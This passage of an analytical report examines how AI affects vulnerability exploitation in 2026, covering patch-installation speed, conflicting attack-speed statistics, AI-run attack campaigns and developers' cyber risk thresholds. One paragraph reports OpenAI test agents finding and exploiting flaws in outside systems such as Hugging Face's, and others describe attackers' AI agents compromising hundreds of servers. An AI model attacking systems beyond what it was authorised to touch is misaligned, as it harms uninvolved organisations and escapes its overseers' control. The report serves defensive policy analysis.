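People who find flaws could reduce maintainers' workload. Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders confirm every flaw before reporting it and include a proposed fix. Stenberg asks for the same, plus a short explanation written by a person, and suggests that anyone with several findings ask how the project would like to receive them. Anthropic says it already considers severity and a maintainer's workload when deciding whom to contact. Google and GitHub now require proof with each report to their reward programmes, though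 Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether this helps.

Better reports reduce the work needed to fix each flaw, but someone still has to do the remaining work. Lbath and colleagues therefore advise organisations that fund open-source security to pay for reviewing reports, writing patches and adapting them to older versions before paying to find more flaws. With more reviewers, a project could keep its embargoes short and still have a fix ready when they end.

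## Whether fixes are installed before attacks come

Once a maintainer releases a fix, operators have to install it before attackers work out an exploit from it. In laboratory tests, the strongest models needed only hours to work out an exploit. The danger to users depends on how many machines still lack the fix when an exploit is ready, and on how many attackers exploit the flaw. Researchers have measured both, but the best-known figures on attack speed appear to contradict one another, and most of them end in the summer of 2026.

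### How quickly operators install fixes

Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on data breaches, as finding that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Attackers were already using these flaws, so operators had a strong reason to fix them first. The figure probably overstates the problem, because an organisation that updates 99 of its 100 affected servers has not fully remediated the flaw. But attackers can still get in through one unpatched server, as they did at Equifax in 2017.

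In the study mentioned earlier, automatic updates reached half of machines in 27 days instead of 41. Programmers who build on other people's libraries can automate updates too. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to their libraries, and only 3% of the updates broke the build, the step that turns source code into a working program. But another study found that most projects kept outdated libraries. Fear of breakage may therefore delay more updates than actual breakage justifies, although a program can build and still misbehave afterwards.

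Firefox and Chrome now have weekly releases, which helps people whose browsers update themselves but does little for a factory that can change its control software only during planned maintenance. The table compares the exposure of four kinds of operator, measured as before by the average number of days a machine is vulnerable after an exploit exists. The factory has maintenance every 180 days, so a fix waits between 0 and 180 days.

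| How operators install the fix | Exposure if the exploit takes 14 days | Exposure if it takes half a day |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over three days | 0 | 1 |
| Silent updates, half of machines every 27 days | 27 | 38 |
| Manual updates, half of machines every 41 days | 47 | 59 |
| At maintenance every 180 days | 77 | 90 |

For the three slower groups, the faster exploit adds between 11 and 13 machine-days of exposure. That is a 41% increase with silent updates but only 17% for the factory, which was already heavily exposed. If nobody would have written an exploit without AI, as may be true for an obscure industrial controller, exposure rises from zero to 90 machine-days.

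The first row resembles CISA's directive BOD 26-04, which tells US government agencies to rank fixes by risk. The criteria are evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much damage it does, and whether the system is exposed to the public. Garrity writes that agencies must install the most urgent fixes within as little as three days. Microsoft's Autopatch typically takes more than twice that long just to offer a fix to most devices.

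Agencies can meet such a deadline only if they know what software they run. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that when PHP's maintainers released urgent fixes in October 2026, operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had installed. An agency that did the same would use up a third of a three-day deadline.

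Evidence of exploitation also comes late, and public lists of exploited flaws are incomplete. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against them. Garrity reports that CISA had added only 12 of these to its list. An operator who waited for a CISA listing would have treated the other 49 as less urgent than they were.

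### Four measures of attack speed

The main series on the time to exploit use different definitions:

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023, an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | About 200 in the first half of 2026, close to earlier levels |
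| CISA's list, analysed by Lbath and colleagues | Median time from publication to listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |

The rows differ on when attacks typically start (before the patch, within a week, or after almost three months) and on whether attacks are speeding up or staying the same. They can all be correct because they cover different flaws.

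In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Garrity sorts them by how long after publication the first evidence of an attack appeared. The 2025 column below comes from a second set of counts in the same report. Those counts are unlabelled, but they closely match the share Garrity gives for flaws attacked on or before the day of publication in 2025.

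| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The 2026 median of 80 days means that about 248 of the 495 flaws had evidence of exploitation within 80 days. If a researcher ignored all later cases, much as Lbath and colleagues do with their 90-day limit, the median would probably fall to a few days. Of the 248 flaws that remain, 116 were under attack by the day of publication, so the middle one, number 124, is the eighth of the 75 in the next row.

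Lbath and colleagues need a cut-off to compare years fairly, since two years have not yet passed for a flaw published in June 2026. But the cut-off leaves out late attacks, and the last three rows of the table show how common those are. In the first half of 2026, 148 of the 495 flaws were more than a year old when the first evidence of exploitation appeared. A model that writes better exploits makes little difference to when an operator installs a fix they have ignored for a year, though it could give attackers a reason to return to old flaws that nobody had thought worth exploiting.

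Old flaws also explain much of the drop in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days. Flaws more than two years old fell from 26% of the list in 2025 to 19% in the first half of 2026, while the share between one month and one year old grew. The share exploited within 31 days, including those exploited before publication, hardly changed, at 38% and 39%. With so many new flaws published, the list would be expected to shift toward younger ones even if attackers worked at the same speed.

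Fast n-day attacks also appear to have nearly doubled. The table shows that VulnCheck recorded 80 flaws in all of 2025 that attackers first used between 1 and 31 days after publication, or about 40 per half-year. In the first half of 2026 it recorded 75. Over the same period, the number of flaws exploited by the day of publication fell from about 128 per half-year to 116. Garrity's steady total of about 200 combines the two groups, so it does not show the increase in fast n-day attacks.

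Some of those 75 flaws may turn out to have been zero-days if investigators find earlier attacks. The number of published flaws also rose by 45% over the previous six months, so the chance that attackers use any particular flaw within a month has risen much less than the number of flaws they use that quickly. That number matters more to operators, though, because each of these flaws requires an urgent update.

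CISA's dates are poorly suited to detecting a change from weeks to hours. The agency lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be days after the attack began. The median has been 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022, so it has little room to fall. If AI makes attacks on disclosed flaws easier, the effect should appear first in the number of flaws attackers exploit, and only later, if at all, in this median.

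Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). On VulnCheck's list for the first half of the year, the share was at most 39%, because only 39% of the flaws were exploited within a month of disclosure. But 61% of those 191 flaws were under attack by the day of publication. A list made up mostly of recent flaws could therefore reach 71% even if attackers had not become faster.

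### Why a negative average says little about n-days

Mandiant's mean of −7 days has attracted attention because it seems to show that patching is now hopeless. An average can be negative only if it includes zero-days, which count as negative numbers because the attack came before the patch. If *z* is the share of zero-days, *B* the average time by which their attacks preceded the patch, and *N* the average delay for n-days, then

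Mean time to exploit = (1 − z) × N − z × B

Suppose that attackers take 20 days after the patch to exploit an n-day and that zero-day attacks start 34 days before the patch. If 28% of exploited flaws are zero-days, the mean time from patch to first attack is 5 days. If 50% are, it is −7. The whole fall in the mean since 2023 could therefore come from a larger share of zero-days, while operators still have 20 days to install each fix for an n-day. The mean could also rise while operators lose time. If attackers learned to exploit n-days in 5 days and the share of zero-days dropped to 20%, the mean would rise from −7 to about −3, but operators would have 15 fewer days to install each of those fixes.

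Long secret attacks distort the mean further. Bilge and Dumitras found that attackers had used zero-days for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Adding one such flaw, counted as −312 days, to a sample of 60 flaws with a mean of 5 days would lower the mean to about zero. Better detection of old attacks can therefore make attackers look faster.

Mandiant's sample must also contain far fewer old flaws than VulnCheck's. Even if every n-day on VulnCheck's list fell at the start of its time band, those flaws would push the mean up to about 268 days. The mean would fall to −7 days only if the 116 flaws exploited by the day of publication had been under attack for an average of more than three years beforehand.

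AI cannot explain most of the decline either. Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023, before systems built on language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, as Lbath and colleagues point out. The series is good evidence that attackers often strike before a patch exists. For n-days, a separate figure for *N* would be more useful.

### Whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds

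Attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI has found, which suggests that publishing more flaws does not mainly supply them with targets. Garrity combined a list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a database from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. One of the 14 was among the 126 published flaws that Garrity had traced to Anthropic.

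Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others, because the overall rate in the first half of 2026 was 1.4%. But that rate measures something different from the rate for AI-found flaws. It is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list divided by the number of CVE records published in the same six months, and the flaws added include some from many earlier years. The 1.4% figure implies that about 35,000 records were published in that time. Attackers exploited roughly 200 of those flaws, or 0.6%, within a month of publication.

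By that comparison, attackers would be about twice as likely to use an AI-found flaw. This comparison is also slightly uneven, because some of the 1,061 AI-found flaws had been public for longer than a month, giving attackers more time to use them. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.8% and 2.2%. The data rules out attackers routinely exploiting whatever AI finds, but it doesn't show whether they somewhat prefer AI-found flaws.

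Google's threat researchers found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. They say this is largely because people tend to point AI agents at important infrastructure. Attackers would choose similar targets.

Public exploit code has not become a more reliable guide to what attackers can do. The median time until such code appeared was 5 days in 2026, up from 1 to 2 days in 2020 to 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. VulnCheck's team had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, putting 2026 on course for about 40% more than 2025. But Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that AI-written fakes are now common for high-profile flaws, and that postings are most often rejected because they contain no exploit code. Attackers who rely on published code therefore have more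 worthless postings to sort through, while those who can have a model write an exploit don't need to publish it or wait for someone else's.

### Google's figures up to August

The most reassuring findings come from the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's half-year data ends in June. Mosk's data covers flaws published up to May and shows no measurable increase in exploited flaws at Glasswing firms. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) includes data up to August and is less reassuring.

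The first, second and last rows below use figures from *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), which summarises the analysis. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) also gives the zero-day averages. The fourth row is the difference between the two rows above it.

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
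| Exploited flaws, total | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Other exploited flaws per month | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk, total | 28 | 75 |

Exploitation that began only after disclosure (n-day exploitation) grew about two and a half times, while zero-day exploitation grew by a little over a third. Google rounds its zero-day averages, so the n-day growth could be anywhere from twofold to more than threefold. Zero-days were still the majority, at 11 of every 18 exploited flaws.

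VulnCheck's list shows a similar rise in fast n-day attacks, although its count of zero-days fell slightly. Greig's news report *Google* (2026) describes Google's 141 as flaws both disclosed and exploited during those eight months, whereas VulnCheck also adds old flaws when attackers first use them. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added were in website content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. Agreement between such different lists makes the increase in n-days more credible than either list would alone.

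Google's researchers raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to compare product versions and study patches, advisories and proofs of concept, which would fit the n-day argument. Attackers also had far more flaws to choose from, as monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. They exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. More disclosures could account for much of the increase in exploitation even if nobody used AI to write an exploit, but AI discovery would still have helped attackers indirectly.

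An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, which was disclosed in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. The attackers went on to steal data and install malicious software. The defensive discovery indirectly helped them by revealing a target they might not have found themselves, and operators had less than a week to respond. It also permanently protected every operator who updated in time from a serious flaw. The attackers need not have used AI to do what Google describes.

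### Attacks run by AI

Attackers' use of AI had become easier to see by September. Earlier in 2026, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model to look for targets, collect exploit tools and start attacks without human intervention. But the confirmed damage came from exploitation the attacker carried out by hand.

GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, from September 2026, reports that a probably Russian-speaking attacker used AI on 31 August to develop, test and use exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage printing. PaperCut often runs on a server connected to the system that controls employees' accounts. The attacker practised on a private copy of the software while preparing a list of targets. Hundreds of AI agents then attacked real servers.

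The attacker started with an empty workspace and made the first break-in just under four hours later, according to the trade publication SC Media. Once under way, the attack compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers in 48 countries and identified 395 victim organisations by name.

Speed after the initial break-in was much less consistent. The attacker gained control of all of an organisation's accounts at only 12 organisations, about 3% of the named victims, and the fastest case took five minutes. The attacker could easily repeat the break-in through an exposed server but usually failed to take over the network behind it, as expected from the earlier argument about layered defences.

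It is unclear whether the campaign is evidence about zero-days or n-days. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days*, calls both flaws zero-days, but writers often keep using that word after a fix comes out. If PaperCut had released fixes before 31 August, this was an n-day campaign, and operators who installed them immediately were safe. Otherwise, no update schedule could have protected them. The speed of the attacks matters in both cases. Lohn and Jackson's model assumed that attackers use an exploit everywhere as soon as it exists, which looked too pessimistic for human attackers but is much closer to what hundreds of agents can do in parallel.

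The campaign also shows that nearly every figure in this section fails to measure the number of victims. It adds two flaws to a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and it would have added the same two if the attacker had broken into only one company. AI could multiply the number of victims per flaw without changing the count of exploited flaws or the time to the first attack.

### The PHP flaws

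Two critical flaws in PHP, which journalists call PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October 2026. Amazon then reported that it had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that far more attempts followed soon after the release, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

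On 23 October, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) found that dozens of experts knew of no attempt that had succeeded, and that most public exploits worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. The security firm Sophos had reported a successful attack but then retracted the report. Google had not confirmed any successful attacks either, but its analyst John Hultquist warned that limited exploitation might already have begun.

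By 28 October, less than a week after this reassurance, hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026). The attacks hit targets in four countries and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. Owners of a firewall that contains PHP usually have to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update, so the date PHP released its fix may be a poor guide to when they could have protected themselves.

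The time to exploit in this case was −4 days if measured to the first attempt, or as much as a week if measured to the first reported success. Mandiant's method would presumably record a negative number. But most attempts came after publication, when a fix was available, so most operators faced an n-day problem. Bilge and Dumitras found the same pattern before 2012, with a little activity before disclosure and much more after it, but in this case the whole sequence took days instead of months.

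The first attackers may have found the flaws themselves or learned of them from a leak, but neither would show that they used AI.

### A tool that turns patches into exploits

In September Google's researchers only suspected that attackers were using AI to turn patches into exploits, but in November they reported a tool that did it. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) describes attackers shifting toward autonomous attacks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google and Mandiant found one framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes the framework as analysing security patches and generating exploits from them.

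Google's finding is the clearest match so far between the laboratory results and what attackers do. Anthropic's experiments had left open whether anyone outside a well-equipped research team would build the surrounding tools that a model needs, and at least one attacker now has. Google used the announcement to promote its own AI security product, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but it was reporting a specific tool that exists rather than making a forecast.

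A single tool cannot explain the rise in n-day exploitation that Google measured up to August. To estimate how much of that rise is due to AI, investigators would have to identify the tools used in a representative sample of intrusions.

### Whether the calm has lasted

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of change in CISA's data. Defenders may have dealt with more flaws, and more serious ones, without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet have been using AI on a large scale, or in ways that would show up in the lists. Public records are not enough to tell these explanations apart. CISA's figures cover only flaws published up to mid-July, before anyone could download GLM 5.3, so most attackers did not yet have access to a model that wrote exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

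The evidence since then favours the second explanation. The PaperCut campaign began three days after GLM 5.3's weights were due, though the timing alone doesn't show which model the attacker used. The campaign and Google's discovery of the patch-to-exploit tool together show that some attackers can now automate work that Unit 42's attacker did by hand. The rise in n-day exploitation had started earlier and was already visible in VulnCheck's figures for the supposedly quiet first half of the year.

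The evidence does not yet show that attackers are now generally exploiting disclosed flaws before defenders install the fixes. Garrity judged in July that the effect of AI discovery had been "real but modest", and a few prominent campaigns are not enough to refute that. Nobody has yet published comparable counts for September to November, and none of the main series measures how many organisations attackers break into. VulnCheck's figures for the second half of 2026 will be a first check. If the increase continues, they should show well over 75 flaws exploited between 1 and 31 days after publication, a larger rise than the growth in disclosures would explain.

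## How AI developers' risk thresholds treat the two capabilities

Several AI developers have published rules that set capability thresholds for hacking, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards, limit a model's release, or both. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of this industry body has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The forum adds that cyber thresholds can be hard to set and test. A rule about zero-days can leave n-day exploitation unrestricted, and a strict rule about either ability can keep useful tools from defenders.

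### The cyber provisions of four developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels that trigger safeguards. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

OpenAI says a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can write working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or if it gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical as the ability either to find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from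 a single broad instruction.

OpenAI has placed models at both levels. It first rated a model High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*, and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an upcoming model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions. OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*.

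In July, agents that OpenAI was testing found and exploited unknown flaws in outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack and that the company had rated earlier models High, not Critical. If the agents ran on one of those earlier models, a model rated below Critical has already done much of what the Critical definition describes. OpenAI could reply that the definition requires success against many hardened systems, and that these targets were too few or too weakly defended to meet it.

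Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, has a single cyber level. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough extra ability ("uplift") to add "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The definition does not mention zero-days, known flaws or complete attacks. Before releasing such a model, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

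Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in important roles, and the automation of research. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate framework that it published to comply with a California law. None of the changes Anthropic lists since it rewrote the policy in February 2026 involve cyber, so no threshold in the policy required the company to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

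Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), lists three cyber outcomes to prevent. The first is a much cheaper or easier attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The second is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software, where human experts would need a month or more to find the flaws. The third is large-scale fraud, which has little to do with either capability.

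The table shows what each threshold explicitly covers. It leaves out Anthropic because its policy has no cyber threshold.

| Threshold | Zero-days | Known flaws | Whole attacks | Uplift to attackers | Defenders patching first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes | No | No | Yes, in complex intrusions | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | No | Yes | No |
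| Meta, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, on fully patched networks | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, version 2 | Yes | No | Yes, on typically secured networks | Yes | No |

No developer in the table mentions known flaws, although attackers use them in most of the attacks that operators could prevent. A model that exploits known flaws can still reach a threshold under the provisions on uplift or whole attacks.

Google comes closest to relying on defenders in its advice on protecting a model's weights from theft. It recommends only moderate security for models at its cyber threshold, partly because automated defence could limit the damage if someone stole one. This reasoning does not affect when a model reaches the threshold.

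### How Meta changed its wording

In the 2025 version, Meta counted zero-days only if a model could find and exploit them "before defenders can find and patch them". A model could therefore be excellent at finding flaws and still not reach the threshold if software owners used similar tools and repaired their code first.

The clause would have been difficult to apply because Meta would have had to predict, before releasing a model, how quickly thousands of software owners would find and repair their flaws. Meta dropped it in version 2. If a model reaches the threshold, Meta now promises to study how much it helps attackers and defenders, taking into account each side's motivation, funding and skill, and to consider giving defenders access through a separate programme. Meta therefore still compares the two sides, but when deciding how to release the model instead of when rating it.

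A less obvious change brings n-day attacks under Meta's framework, although the framework doesn't name them. The 2025 version counted complete attacks only on networks that were fully patched and followed the best security practices, so a model that could break into any company a week behind on updates would not have met this condition. Version 2 instead refers to networks with security typical of their kind. Such networks contain n-days because operators often install fixes late, so attacks that use them now count if they cause enough harm.

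Meta also publishes some of the test scores it uses. It first gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back the planned release until it has run harder tests. This first threshold is low, because a model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

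After the harder tests, a model would earn a final rating of High if, for example, it completed a realistic attack on a company-sized network without setting off an alarm, or exploited a critical flaw in popular real software. Meta can still release a model rated High if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

### What each kind of threshold would restrict

A threshold on finding zero-days covers an ability that few models have and that operators can do little to defend against. It also addresses the most serious attackers, such as states that want access to a well-defended network. But software owners need the same ability so that they can find flaws before attackers do.

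OpenAI and Meta reduce this conflict by requiring exploitation as well as discovery. A model that finds thousands of flaws but cannot exploit any of them would not meet their zero-day conditions. The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws may not last long in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 was poor at exploiting the flaws it found in Firefox, but a month later Mythos Preview was good at both. Defenders also use exploits to confirm flaws and check repairs, and Meta acknowledges that offensive and defensive behaviour are difficult to separate cleanly.

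A threshold on n-day exploitation would cover a more common kind of harm than one on zero-day ability, and it would be easier to test. An evaluator can take last month's security fixes, which the model has not seen in training, and count how many the model turns into exploits. An evaluator who tests zero-day ability on real software has to report the new flaws the model finds, and can't easily tell how many it missed.

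A threshold for n-day exploits is hard to set. Language models could already exploit some disclosed flaws in 2024, so a rule that covered any working exploit would have applied to models that posed little danger. A developer could instead set a minimum rate, such as working exploits for a quarter of the past month's serious fixes, each within a day. Mythos Preview would have passed that threshold in Anthropic's Windows test, where it succeeded in 8 of 21 cases and Opus 4.8 succeeded in none.

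Even a well-chosen rate is less useful once attackers can download a model that exceeds it. After the release of GLM 5.3, a company that restricted its own model would deny attackers less than before. Google accounts for this by considering its own release less likely to add much risk if another public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. A Google model would still count as reaching the threshold, because Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but the company could accept weaker safeguards for it.

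That is reasonable for one company, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy because of a similar problem. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

### Two invented models

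Two imaginary models show how much the wording of a risk threshold matters. Finder has searched source code and found 300 serious unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems, and it has written working remote exploits for three of them. Reader finds almost no unknown flaws, but given a published fix, it writes a working exploit four times out of ten, usually within hours. Neither can carry out a complete attack without help.

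Under OpenAI's framework, Finder reaches High. The definition sets no minimum number of exploits, so three are enough if the targets are well defended. To reach Critical, Finder would need to exploit flaws in many hardened systems. If it had found the same 300 flaws but exploited none, it would not meet the zero-day condition.

Reader is harder to classify. It usually exploits flaws whose fixes have been released, which are not zero-days, so that work doesn't meet that condition. But Firefox's fixes have appeared in public source code before their release, and under RAND's definition the flaws are still zero-days until the fixes are released. Reader could therefore write zero-day exploits, as RAND defines them, by reading Mozilla's code. The wording of the High level doesn't make clear which definition applies.

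Reader could also reach High by giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. An exploit is only one part of an intrusion, so how much Reader helps depends on whether writing exploits is what holds attackers back. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies look for such bottlenecks when they work out how a model could cause harm. But Reader might be most useful to criminals who break into hundreds of exposed servers at once, as in the PaperCut campaign. Those attacks need not be complex or stealthy, so Reader could make them much more common without reaching High.

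Under Meta's framework, both models would probably do well enough on the simple challenges to be provisionally rated High. One kind of challenge is to gain access to a single vulnerable machine, which suits Reader if the machine has a known flaw. The harder tests would then confirm Finder's rating if any of its three exploits relied on a critical flaw that attackers could use to cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

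Reader's final rating would depend on how Meta interprets its own rules. The outcome Meta wants to prevent involves zero-days, but its example of a High-rated result requires only a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. Reader's exploits could therefore count under the example, even though the outcome would exclude them. Reader might also qualify by automating a step that currently slows attackers down, which Meta lists among its harder tests.

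| Model | OpenAI | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finder, with three exploits | High | High, if the flaws are critical |
| Finder, with no exploits | Does not meet the zero-day condition for High | Provisionally High, then probably moderate |
| Reader | Possibly below High | Provisionally High, then unclear |

Under its definition, Google could assess both models the same way, by asking how much harm each would add. But Google gives no figure for how much uplift is enough, so outsiders cannot predict how it would rate either model.

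### Early access for defenders as a game

A developer can also give a model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long such a head start should last using a Stackelberg game, a game-theory model in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond. The AI developer first chooses how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three flaws for 48 weeks.

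The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and use it to work out an exploit. Each side can attempt one step a week, and the chance of success depends on that side's AI model. After the release, another 11% of machines install the patch every week, so all of them have it after about nine weeks. In each week that the attacker uses an exploit, the damage is proportional to the share of machines still unpatched.

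The developer chooses a window of W weeks to maximise

U = u − c × W

where *u* is the defender's welfare, which is negative because it consists of damage plus a small cost for the defender's work, and *c* is what each week of delay costs the developer. With W = 0, both sides get the new model at once. The developer can also withhold it from everyone for all 48 weeks, which the researchers call an embargo.

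The averages below follow from the researchers' success rates for a single flaw. They don't account for attackers working backwards from the patch. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/p weeks on average.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks to release a patch | Weeks to write an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
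| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

When both sides use Mythos Preview, the exploit is ready about three weeks before the patch. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out a week and a half before the exploit.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the GPT-4o row the defender has the same extra steps and still finishes first on average. The models also improved proportionally more at attack. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rose from 4% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rose from 9% to 31%.

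In the full game with two flaws, giving both sides ever better models made attacks about a quarter more frequent but left the defender's losses almost unchanged. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best choice was to give defenders a 24-week head start. Compared with immediate public release, this reduced the defender's losses by about a quarter and the frequency of attacks by about a fifth.

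The rules of the game almost guarantee that a head start helps defenders. An attacker with the better model could always limit itself to the older model's results by acting less often, so keeping the better model from attackers can't increase the damage they do. An embargo is also unlikely to be the best option, since it costs the developer as much as a 48-week head start but leaves the defender with the older model. The game is more useful for estimating the size of the benefit, which depends on uncertain numbers.

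The success rates are estimates that GPT-5.1, a language model, made from benchmark results while playing five different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Landolt and colleagues varied the rates at random within the range of these estimates, and a head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. But because all five estimates came from one model, they could share the same error, in which case the true rates would lie outside that range.

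The length of the head start is even less certain. The best window falls from 24 weeks to 12 if there is one flaw instead of two. Real software owners may have hundreds of flaws and larger teams to fix them. The researchers also had no data on what delay costs a developer, so they chose a value at which the best window fell between zero and the maximum. They say the result identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

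The game may overstate how well early access works, because it assumes that no attacker gets the new model before the window closes and that no rival developer releases a similar one. But GLM 5.3's weights were due 143 days after Glasswing's launch, 25 days before the recommended window would have ended. Each step in the game also takes at least a week, so it can't represent an attacker who turns a patch into an exploit in hours. The game exaggerates the damage by assuming that the attacker has no costs and always tries to do as much harm as possible.

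Landolt and colleagues found that the game's results depended most on how quickly defenders wrote and tested patches, and least on how quickly attackers worked backwards from those patches to the flaws. The attackers' speed at this mattered least partly because of the game's design, which lets an attacker who is slow at it search for the flaw independently at a similar speed. The importance of patching is consistent with the argument that repair capacity limits what defenders gain from AI.

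Google takes the size of a release into account, and Meta promises to consider early access for defenders, so the researchers' criticism that existing safety frameworks decide only whether to release a model, and not how, is too strong. But neither company specifies how long defenders' head start should last, or what they should have repaired before it ends.

### Checking users and filtering training data

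A head start based on timing ends when the public gets the model. A developer can instead limit dangerous functions to people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic and OpenAI do this for their strongest cyber models. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI was piloting trusted access for cyber work in February, and the report's title mentions $10 million in credits. Google lists user verification among its possible safeguards, and Meta promises to offer such functions to qualified customers where appropriate.

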